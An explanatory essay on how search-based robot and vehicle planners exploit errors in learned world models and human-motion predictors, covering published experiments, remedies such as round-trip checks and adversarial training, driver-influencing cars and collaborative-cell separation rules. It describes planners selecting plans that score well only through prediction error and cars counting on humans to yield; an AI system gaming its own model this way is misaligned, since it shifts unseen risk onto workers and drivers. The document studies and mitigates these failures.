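The optimiser's curse treats errors as random draws, but a trained world model's errors are more like fixed faults. Unless the model has randomness built in, the same plan gets the same wrong prediction every time. A search that improves its plan step by step can converge on such an error. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An optimiser can adjust an image's pixels until the classifier is confident that it shows a cat, when a person would see only coloured blocks. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

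Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model" in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They demonstrated this on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a neural network on about half a million steps of simulated operation to predict the reactor's behaviour, then used gradient descent to search for valve settings over the next 30 hours that would raise output from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour.

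The objective also included a target pressure of 2,850 kilopascals, 150 below the level at which the reactor must shut down. The plan moved the valves abruptly, the reactor's behaviour differed greatly from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded the limit. The 150-kilopascal margin gave no protection because it applied only to the predicted pressure.

To fix this, they penalised unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove artificial noise from recorded stretches of operation. This network changes unfamiliar stretches much more than familiar ones, so the size of the change can serve as the penalty. With the penalty added, the plan reached the new output in about ten hours, much faster than the reactor's conventional controllers.

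On a simulated two-legged runner, planning by gradient descent failed completely without the penalty. The cross-entropy method did better, and the penalty raised its average score from 10,955 to 12,967, although scores varied by around 3,000. The penalty also made the runner less likely to try anything new, and its learning stalled after about ten episodes.

Boney and colleagues expected a more efficient optimiser to be more likely to choose plans that score well only because the prediction is wrong. If they were right, giving a planner more time to search could make its plans worse.

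### Working plans that the search gave up

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li tested this on newer world models and found that predicted cost can keep falling while true cost rises. They used three sets of trained models that other researchers had released: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, these models predict the features of future images.

In the Wall task, an agent has to reach a goal through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube to a target. In each of 30 iterations, the cross-entropy planner drew 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. Tian and colleagues ran a single search and executed its current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state, whereas most benchmarks measure only whether the robot succeeds after replanning.

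On the Wall task with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30, where the search normally ends, and to 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling the whole time. By the last iteration, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. In every case where a working plan could be compared with the failing plan that replaced it, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

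They repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples action sequences but averages them all, giving more weight to lower-cost sequences.

| Task and world model | Planner | Share of solved problems lost by the last iteration | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
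| Reacher, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
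| PushT, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the harm, because a problem counts as solved if any one of thirty plans solved it, and a borderline plan will often succeed at one iteration and fail at the last. The net change is smaller. On Wall with the cross-entropy method, the planner solved about 83 of the 148 problems at its best iteration and 58 at its last, a loss of 30%. On Cube the success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64.

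Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs to see what the search was selecting for. At iteration 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. By iteration 20 this had dropped to 44%, so model error accounted for more than half of the predicted difference. This fits the pattern in Smith and Winkler's table. Early candidates differ a lot in quality, but once the search has removed the bad ones, the remaining candidates differ mostly in prediction error.

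### Why the failing plans look normal

One safeguard is to inspect the final plan and reject it if its prediction looks strange. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this on problems that the planner had solved at some point. They rated how well each score separated failing plans from working ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

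These scores fail because they are based on the predicted ending, which the planner has already optimised. It searched for actions whose predicted ending looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image would be. At the fixture, the equivalent is a prediction in which the worker's hands are out and the arm has the bracket, an ordinary scene that won't happen.

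Checking the actions helped a little on Wall, where failing plans often used larger movements than any in the training data. The share of such movements in a plan scored 0.63 on Wall but only 0.56 on Cube, because most failing plans on Cube combined ordinary movements in a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues traced the large movements on Wall to a fault in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels show it moving one. DINO-WM learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. It therefore predicted only half the actual change in the agent's position for each action, and the planner exploited this error by choosing movements that were too large.

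Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels made little difference, so the improvement came from correcting the labels. The most dramatic result in the study therefore comes largely from a data error. This makes it weaker evidence about well-made world models, but stronger evidence that ordinary validation can miss such errors, as it did here. Similarly, if the recordings of the worker at the fixture timestamped each withdrawal 0.2 seconds too early, a predictor trained and tested on them could pass validation and still lead the planner to send the arm in 0.2 seconds too soon.

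### Repairing the planner

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies, each with a single search and no replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method alone | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Twice as many iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Actions clipped to the training range | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Early stopping | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
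| Ensemble of five predictors | 0.61 | not reported | not reported |
| Reading back each action | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Reading back the sum of each block | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Corrected position labels | 0.82 | not applicable | not applicable |

Clipping limits each action to the range in the training data. It helps on Wall but does worse than the unaided planner on the other two tasks. Early stopping ends the search after a number of iterations chosen using separate problems, so it cannot beat the best plan that the unaided search passes through.

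An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the planner adds a penalty for disagreement. This roughly follows Smith and Winkler's advice to trust some estimates less than others. The ensemble reached 0.61 on Wall. However, models trained on the same faulty data can make the same error, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

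The best remedy that left the faulty labels alone was the paper's own, which it calls a round-trip check. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates what actions would take the robot from one to the other. If the plan contains different actions, the world model has predicted a movement that those actions wouldn't produce. The planner adds the mismatch to the predicted cost $\hat c(a)$ of the plan $a$:

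$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are consecutive predicted states, $g$ is the small network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The world models predict one state for every block of five actions. There are $H$ blocks, and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$.

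The network estimates the sum of the actions because different sequences of actions can lead to the same place. Stepping left and then up, for example, leads to the same place as stepping up and then left. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost perfectly but did no better on individual actions than guessing their average. This probably explains why ACID, an earlier method that estimates each action, did less well.

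The check can miss some bad plans and still work, as long as it penalises bad plans more than good ones by enough to outweigh the world model's scoring error. On Wall it cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%, and for MPPI on JEPA-WM it raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.94. It increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. The seven combinations that had lost the most all improved, five of them significantly. On Reacher, where the arm's joints respond to torque in more complicated ways, the gain was only from 0.37 to 0.41.

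When the planner was already reliable, the check didn't help significantly and sometimes seemed to do harm. On PushT with JEPA-WM, for example, the success rate dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues advise first testing a planner on about 50 problems, and not adding the check if the planner rarely loses a problem it has solved. Prediction error is a poor substitute for this test. When they recalibrated LeWM's TwoRoom model, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

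Replanning hides much of this problem. The released protocol for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent try again. With a second attempt, the planner succeeded on 88% of problems without the check and 89% with it. Replanning helped less on Cube, where the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. A failed first attempt in either task only wastes time, but a first attempt at the fixture could hit the worker's hands.

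Searching against a learned score can improve a planner's results. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method to maximise a learned score for driving plans, and benchmark results improved for all seven planners they tried. Their search starts from plans that an existing planner has proposed, which may keep it close to ordinary driving.

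### Training the model on its own weak points

Another approach keeps the planner unchanged and makes the world model harder to exploit. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) did this for planners that use gradient descent, in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They first measured the gap between the true and predicted distance to the goal on PointMaze, a navigation task. The gap grew during the search with gradient descent, but there was almost no gap with the cross-entropy method. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems for the cross-entropy method on PointMaze, though their results on Wall show that the method isn't safe in general.

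Agrawal and colleagues then tried two kinds of extra training. In online world modelling, they ran the planner, executed its plans in a simulator, and trained the model on what happened. In adversarial world modelling, they shifted recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to predict the correct outcome despite the shift.

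Online training left success unchanged on Wall, at 80%, and on PushT, at 76%, even though it trains the model on the plans whose outcomes it mispredicted. Adversarial training raised success to 96% on Wall and 92% on PushT, and from 68% to 98% on PointMaze. On all three tasks it matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the planning time. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the model had lacked smoothness rather than data. Adversarial training removed many of the small dips in predicted cost where gradient descent had been getting stuck.

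These success rates include replanning, so they don't show how often a single search still ends in a bad plan. Adversarial training can't correct faulty recordings, because the model learns to reproduce the recorded outcomes.

### Would the same thing happen with people?

None of these experiments includes a person the robot must avoid. Agrawal and colleagues used recordings of real human movement in one test, but the planner chose the body's joint angles to reach a target pose, whereas a worker at a fixture decides for herself when to move her hands.

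A search can exploit a human motion predictor in the same way only if the predictor's errors differ from plan to plan. The predictor in the fixture example does not take the arm's possible actions into account when it forecasts the worker's exit. If its estimate is 0.6 seconds too early, the error is the same for every plan. The planner will still use up whatever margin the forecast seems to allow, but it can't find a more favourable forecast by searching through plans.

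Replanning brings back some of the selection, because the arm starts moving on the first forecast that shows it can go in. Suppose 1% of forecasts show this wrongly. If the planner makes ten forecasts during a one-second wait and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear is almost 10%. The true figure would be lower, because successive forecasts rely on nearly the same images and their errors are correlated. The next forecast may also correct the mistake if the arm can still stop.

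Some predictors take the robot's plan as an input so that they can forecast how people will react to it. Each candidate plan then has its own forecast, with its own error, and the search can look for an approach for which the predictor forecasts that the worker will pull her hands away. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that such predictors may make a planner too aggressive, because it implicitly expects others to yield. The round-trip check would offer little protection, because it tests whether the arm's actions match the arm's predicted movement, and they could match perfectly even if the forecast of the worker was wrong.

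*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) comes closest to testing a planner of this kind. The researchers ran a simulated self-driving car through 96 traffic scenes, using a predictor that took the car's candidate plans into account. One of the failure detectors they tried flags a scene when the car's actual reward falls near the bottom of the range predicted during planning, and it flagged all 96. The predictions were far too optimistic, but the search may not be the cause. The predictor had learned from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers suspect that the simulated drivers behaved differently from the recorded ones. They didn't vary how long the planner searched, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

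Their study also shows that large prediction errors are a poor guide to which scenes went badly. They ranked the scenes by regret, a measure of how much better the car could have done had it known what the other drivers would do. The scenes with the most regret overlapped by only 35% with those with the largest prediction errors. In one scene, most of a large error came from a distant vehicle that didn't affect the car's plan.

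Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*, trained an adversarial forecaster to predict pedestrian movements that would make the robot's plan go badly but were close to what people had actually done. They trained a planner against it at the same time. An ordinary planner avoided people who moved as the most likely forecast predicted but collided with people who followed the adversarial one. In a crowd simulator, the planner trained on adversarial forecasts had fewer collisions. The results were noisier on recordings of real pedestrians.

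Kedia and colleagues show that a small, plausible change in how people move can cause a plan based on the most likely forecast to fail. But their adversary searches for human movements that spoil a given plan, whereas an exploiting planner searches for a plan that looks better than it is because the forecast is wrong.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a planner's plans get worse the longer it searches against a human motion predictor. A simulator could test this without putting anyone near a moving robot. It could replay recordings of real workers, execute the arm's plan after each search iteration, and compare the predicted clearance with the actual one. Recorded workers don't react to the arm, so testing a predictor that forecasts reactions would require simulated people, and the result would depend on how readily they moved out of the arm's way.

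## When the planner counts on people to give way

Most people will move aside when they notice a machine coming towards them. A planner that predicts this can send the robot first, but the time this saves depends on the person actually moving. How far a planner can rely on such movements depends on how it models the person. The simplest planners treat the person as a moving obstacle whose path stays the same whatever the robot does. Others model the person as an agent who responds to the robot, and some plan the person's movements and the robot's in a single optimisation.

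### What each model lets the planner assume

Let $r$ be the robot's action sequence, $h$ the person's movements, and $J_R(r,h)$ the robot's predicted cost. If the person is a moving obstacle, the planner takes a fixed forecast $\hat h$ and solves

$$\min_r\;J_R(r,\hat h)$$

It can avoid a predicted conflict only by changing $r$. If the person responds to the robot, the forecast depends on the plan:

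$$\min_r\;J_R\big(r,h^*(r)\big),\qquad h^*(r)=\arg\min_h J_H(r,h)$$

Here $J_H$ is the cost that the planner supposes she is minimising. The planner can now search for an $r$ that makes her move. In joint optimisation, it chooses her movements as well:

$$\min_{r,\,h}\;J_R(r,h)+\alpha J_H(r,h)-\beta\log p(h)$$

The last term penalises movements with a low predicted probability $p(h)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, the planner can choose $h$ regardless of what the person is likely to do. The robot's predicted cost then can't be higher than under the other two models, because the planner could always choose the $h$ they use.

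At the fixture, the obstacle planner predicts that the worker's hands will be clear at 2.0 seconds and has the arm arrive at 2.1. Suppose a second predictor has learned from recordings that she usually pulls her hands out half a second earlier when the arm starts towards her. The arm can then arrive at 1.6 seconds. A joint planner with no likelihood term assigns her whatever exit time lets the arm arrive soonest, and the arm needs only about a second to get there.

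| Model of the worker | Her hands are out at (seconds) | Arm arrives at (seconds) | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Agent who responds | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Decision variable, no likelihood term | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

All three plans leave the same predicted gap of 14 centimetres. If she ignores the arm and finishes at 2.0 seconds as usual, only the first plan avoids her hands.

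### The freezing robot problem

The argument for modelling people's reactions starts from a failure of obstacle planners in crowds, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Suppose a robot in a station hall needs a gap to stay open for a few seconds, and each of 20 people nearby has a 10% chance of walking into it. If the planner treats those chances as independent of each other and of the robot, it calculates only a 12% chance that the gap will stay open, so no reasonable limit on collision risk would let the robot go. Better forecasts don't always help, because a dense crowd may have no gap until someone makes one. People get through such crowds because others shift slightly to let them pass.

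*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates that people will cooperate with it to avoid collisions. The robot's predictor uses a method called interacting Gaussian processes to assign probabilities to combinations of the robot's and people's paths, and it treats combinations in which they avoid each other as likely.

The same problem occurs on roads. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes self-driving cars that wait for the other driver to pass before changing lanes, and that sit at a junction with no way to wave anyone through. These cars treat other drivers as obstacles to avoid, so they never edge forward to see whether someone will let them in.

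A robot can also avoid freezing without relying on people to yield. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) has the robot predict pedestrians' paths, work out the zone in which it could freeze or get in people's way, and steer around that zone. This requires room to go around, which a robot in a narrow corridor doesn't have. The arm at the fixture doesn't face this problem. An obstacle planner there loses fractions of a second and never freezes, because the worker takes her hands out on every cycle anyway.

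### A car that merges ahead

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner for a car that shares the road with one human driver. The car maximises its own reward $R_R$, on the assumption that the driver will respond in the way that is best for her:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

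Here $x_0$ is the current state of the road, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the car's and the driver's steering and acceleration over a short horizon. This is the responder model above, with rewards instead of costs.

The driver's reward $R_H$ is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from the other car. Sadigh and her co-authors learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the weights that make recorded driving most probable. The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed preset routes.

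The planner improves its plan by following the gradient of the car's reward:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term is what the car gains directly by changing its own actions, and the second is what it gains by changing the driver's actions. The second term is zero for a planner that treats the driver as an obstacle.

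A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares two planners for a car changing lanes. The planner that treats the other driver as an obstacle merges behind her, while the one that models her response merges ahead because it predicts that she will brake. The second method also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at a four-way stop so that the other driver will go first.

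The model simplifies the driver in two ways that matter for safety. She takes the car's plan as fixed and never tries to influence it, as if the car always had the first move. She also responds to the car's actual plan for the whole horizon, so she can start braking before the car has visibly begun to merge. A real driver needs time to notice the car and react. Sadigh argues that the horizon is short enough that a driver should be able to extrapolate what the car is doing. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well in adversarial situations, but expects it to be good enough for everyday driving.

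### What the driving study measured

To test whether real people respond as predicted, the researchers put ten licensed drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the automated car's reward covered ordinary driving, such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a reward for one of three effects on the human driver: slowing her down, moving her to the left or right, or getting her to cross a junction first.

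All three effects appeared on average, although drivers' movements did not match the model exactly. They drove significantly more slowly when the car planned to slow them, generally because it had merged in front of them. They moved to the intended side when it blocked the other lanes, and they went first at the junction significantly more often.

So the study shows that a car can influence drivers when it is rewarded for doing so. It doesn't directly measure how often a car rewarded only for saving time would rely on a reaction that never comes. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that planning with a model of how the person will respond is more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. They also describe the obstacle approach as "physically safe", though defensive and hard for others to read. A later overview,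 *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, goes further and calls the influencing actions "in many settings safer".

A shift in the average is weak evidence for that claim, because safety depends on the few drivers who don't react. Even if all ten drivers had braked every time, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about a quarter of all drivers failing to brake. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 200 would take about 600 drivers with no failures.

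Sadigh acknowledges in the thesis that some drivers "would not actually brake when the car merges in front of them", and that even a considerate driver may be looking at a phone. Sadigh calls for more emphasis on safety before anyone uses the method on a road. A later chapter describes a search for driver behaviour that stays close to the learned model but still ends in a collision, which found some in a driving example.

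### If the worker doesn't react

The risk is easier to calculate at the fixture, where the arm saves half a second per bracket by arriving at 1.6 seconds instead of 2.1. If a conflict is as bad as losing 100 seconds of work, arriving early is worthwhile only if the worker fails to pull back less than once in 200 cycles. If she is looking away on one cycle in 20 and the arm can't stop in time, arriving early loses an average of 5 seconds per cycle to save half a second.

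A planner that predicts only one response can't account for the chance that a person won't give way, however high the penalty for a conflict. It needs the probability that the person won't respond to the specific plan it is considering, since people are more likely to miss a robot approaching from behind than one approaching from the front.

Replanning helps less here than it does with an obstacle planner. If the arm waits for her to finish, the cameras can show how far she has got before it sets off. But if the plan depends on her reacting to the arm's approach, the arm has to start moving towards her before there is any reaction to detect.

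The half second saved also benefits the station, while the worker is the one whose hand gets bruised. Even when she pulls back in time, she may leave a bracket crooked, and the robot's cost function has no term for reseating it. Her habit of moving may also be one reason the recordings look so favourable. If workers pull their hands away because the arm frightens them, a predictor trained on those recordings will predict that people reliably make room.

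People also count on each other to give way, and traffic would be slower if they didn't. But a driver who edges into a lane can usually see whether the other driver has noticed her, and she will be in the crash herself if she is wrong.

### Testing whether someone is paying attention

Sadigh and colleagues tried to give their car a similar ability to check. Instead of one model of the driver, the car holds a probability distribution $b$ over several, and updates it after each of her actions. The 2017 thesis uses two models, one attentive and one distracted. The distracted model gives less weight to avoiding collisions. The car's reward then includes a bonus for learning which kind of driver it has met:

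$$r=\lambda\,\big[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big]+r_R$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the bracket is how much uncertainty an action removes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the car will give up to learn about the driver. To earn the bonus, the car picks actions that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to differently. It might move slightly into the driver's lane, or brake a little in front of her.

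Eight drivers took part in the test, again in a simulator. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The probing car told attentive drivers from distracted ones more accurately than a car that only watched. When a driver was distracted, the probing car went back to its own lane, or stopped at the junction and backed up to make room.

This is a direct test with people who weren't attending, and it shows that a planner can avoid relying on them once it has detected that they are distracted. But the car's estimates were uncertain. Across all the runs, its estimated probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Those averages include the early part of each run, when the car had little evidence, but they are far from the 99.5% confidence that the early entry at the fixture would need. The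 car also detects distraction by moving towards the driver, so that movement has to leave enough room for a driver who does nothing.

The thesis also reports that the car's ordinary reward, which trades off safety against progress, wasn't adequate for these experiments. In some cases it led the car dangerously close to the human driver, and even to collisions in simulation.

### The person's path as a decision variable

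*Planning Coordinated Human-Robot Motions with Neural Network Full-Body Prediction Models* (Kratzer, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2022) takes the third approach. Its optimiser adjusts the robot's path and the person's predicted path together until both reach their goals without colliding. The method starts from a cost like the joint one above, with a term for how likely the person's movement is.

The fixture shows how much such a term can restrain the optimiser. Suppose the worker's exit time follows a bell curve centred on 2.0 seconds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the arm follows right behind her hands. If a second of the arm's time has weight $w$ against one unit of log-likelihood, the planner picks the exit time $h$ that minimises

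$$w\,h+\frac{(h-2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The minimum is at $h=2-w\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.3$ and $w=1$, the plan has her leaving at 1.91 seconds, only slightly early. With $w=10$, it has her leaving at 1.1 seconds, three standard deviations ahead of the forecast. She would be out by then in about one of every 750 cycles.

This planner makes the arm wait less when the forecast is less certain. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.6 seconds moves the worker's assigned exit from 0.09 to 0.36 seconds early at $w=1$. In the earlier calculation, where the planner penalised the probability of a conflict, the same doubling made the arm wait longer. The likelihood term penalises only how unusual her assigned movement is, not the chance that she will leave later than assigned, which is 62% even in the mild case with $\sigma=0.3$ and $w=1$. A planner with a perfectly accurate likelihood can therefore still send the robot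 in sooner when the worker's timing is more variable.

In practice, Kratzer and colleagues replace the likelihood with something easier to compute. A neural network trained on recorded human motion produces the forecast, and the optimiser can alter the forecast by adjusting the network's inputs. A penalty on the size of these adjustments keeps the result near the original forecast, which they assume has much the same effect as maximising likelihood. The network also limits strange movements, because it generates only the kinds of motion it has learned. For example, nobody walks backwards in the recordings, so the planner can't readily have a person back out of the robot's way.

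Neither safeguard measures how likely a real person is to make the adjusted movement. A small adjustment to the inputs can sometimes change the output a lot, as with adversarial examples.

They tested the method on 76 recorded reaching movements, with a simulated robot whose route was likely to cross the person's. They varied the weights on the person and the robot and compared the results with a planner that left all the avoiding to the robot.

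| Planner | Person's path (metres) | Robot's path (metres) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does all the avoiding | 1.32 | 3.19 | 58% |
| Joint, person's weight 100 times the robot's | 1.33 | 2.97 | 58% |
| Joint, equal weights | 1.32 | 2.72 | 78% |
| Joint, robot's weight 100 times the person's | 1.45 | 2.34 | 83% |

Favouring the robot gave the highest success rate and the shortest median path for the robot, but the person's median path was about 9% longer than when the planner favoured her. A trial counted as a success if the paths planned for the robot and the person both reached their goals without colliding. The people in the recordings had never met the robot, so the 83% success rate measures how often the optimiser found two compatible paths, not how often a person would follow the one planned for her.

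Adjusting a forecast can make it more accurate. In another test, Kratzer and colleagues gave the optimiser the actual final position of the person's hand, and its error in predicting her body position after two seconds fell from 41 to 25 centimetres. The adjustment helped because it used a fact about her movement, whereas a requirement that she stay clear of the robot's path often reflects only what the robot needs.

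The distinction matters less when the person has a reason to walk towards the robot, such as waiting for it to hand over a plate. In handovers, joint planning succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 32% for a robot using the unadjusted forecast. Kratzer and colleagues plan to try the method on a real robot that replans when the person departs from her assigned path. On a laptop, their optimiser took about two seconds to plan two seconds of movement, even assuming that it computed the constraints in parallel, though they expect better hardware to help.

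### Cooperative and predictable plans

Including the person's cost in the robot's objective, by raising $\alpha$ in the joint formula, answers the charge of selfishness by correcting how the inconvenience is shared, but it doesn't protect a person who fails to react. If leaving half a second early means a full second of rework for the worker, a planner that gives her time the same weight as the arm's will let her finish. But the planner still counts only the cost of the movement it predicts she will make. If leaving early loses her only a tenth of a second, the cooperative planner will still send the arm in early, and she is in as much danger as before if she is looking the other way.

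Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, change what the robot does with its predictor. They use it to forecast the robot itself, as a stand-in for what others expect the robot to do, and penalise plans that differ from this forecast:

$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[J_k(x_k,u_k)+\gamma^k\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_k)\,\|\,p(x_k)\big)\Big]$$

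$J_k$ is the ordinary cost at step $k$, $q$ describes where the plan puts the robot, and $p$ describes where the predictor expects it to be. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for being surprising, and $\gamma$ reduces that penalty for later steps, where the forecast is less reliable.

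With this method, the robot adapts to people's expectations, whereas the merging car relied on people to adapt to it. Chiva Gil and colleagues report trajectories with lower cost-function values and less planning effort in problems with several robots. They also report safer trajectories in scenarios from recorded human driving, even when only one car uses the method. In a factory, an arm that moves in a regular pattern could help a worker who isn't watching it, because she can learn when it comes.

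Predictable timing is different from a safety margin. If the arm has always come in a tenth of a second behind the worker's hands, a predictor trained on the station's records will predict that gap, and the penalty will hold the arm to it. On the day she fumbles a bracket, the arm will still move as expected, and her hands may be in its way.

Schaefer, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Neural Network Gradients within Trajectory Optimization for Proactive Human-Robot Interactions*, keep the model of people's reactions but reverse its use. Their predictor makes two forecasts for each pedestrian, one that ignores the robot and one that takes its plan into account. The planner adds a cost when they differ:

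$$J_{\text{int}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\log p_R^k\big(\bar u^k_i\big)$$

For each of $N$ pedestrians, $\bar u^k_i$ is one of $Z$ typical movements predicted with no robot present, and $p_R^k$ is the forecast given the robot's plan. The cost is low if the plan would probably leave people's movements unchanged. A plan that makes someone step aside now has a higher cost, even if it saves the robot time.

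Errors in the predictor then do less harm. If the predictor overestimates how readily people react, the merging car becomes bolder, but this robot expects to disturb people more and keeps further away. Schaefer and colleagues tested the robot's planner among up to ten simulated pedestrians and found it safer and more efficient than the other planners they tried. In one scene, the robot waited for someone to pass and then went straight to its goal, where a simpler planner would have taken a long detour.

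The disturbance cost is still one term in a sum, and enough time pressure could outweigh it. Schaefer and colleagues say that safety competes with other objectives when it appears only in the cost, so they add a separate constraint that allows for people moving in the worst possible way. Separation rules for factory robots also allow for a worker who walks towards the machine.

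## Collaborative robot cells and the separation rule

Factories usually fence off robot arms, and opening the gate stops the robot. A collaborative cell has no fence, so people can work beside the arm or walk up to it. One way to keep them safe is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot when a person comes closer than a computed distance.

Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe external observer systems built into the cell to monitor the separation between people and the robot. Laser scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person. A controller compares this measurement with the protective separation distance, which is the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. If the person is closer than that, the controller either slows the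 robot until it could stop in the space available or halts it. The controller recalculates the protective distance as the person and the robot move.

A separate controller of this kind does not use the planner's cost function. It slows the arm whenever the arm gets too close to someone, however low the plan's predicted cost. The planner therefore can't gain speed by letting the arm move closer to people, as it can when closeness only adds a penalty to the cost. The protection still depends on the inputs to the calculation, including an assumption about what the person will do next.

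### Adding up the distance

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets it out as a sum of six terms:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1.0 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react to a stop signal and another 0.3 seconds to brake. When safety engineers don't measure a person's speed, they conventionally assume the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. The other values are illustrative.

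| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| $S_r$ | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| $S_s$ | The robot's travel while braking | given | 0.15 |
| $C$ | Intrusion distance: how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it | given | 0.20 |
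| $Z_d+Z_r$ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | given | 0.10 |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | sum | 1.19 |

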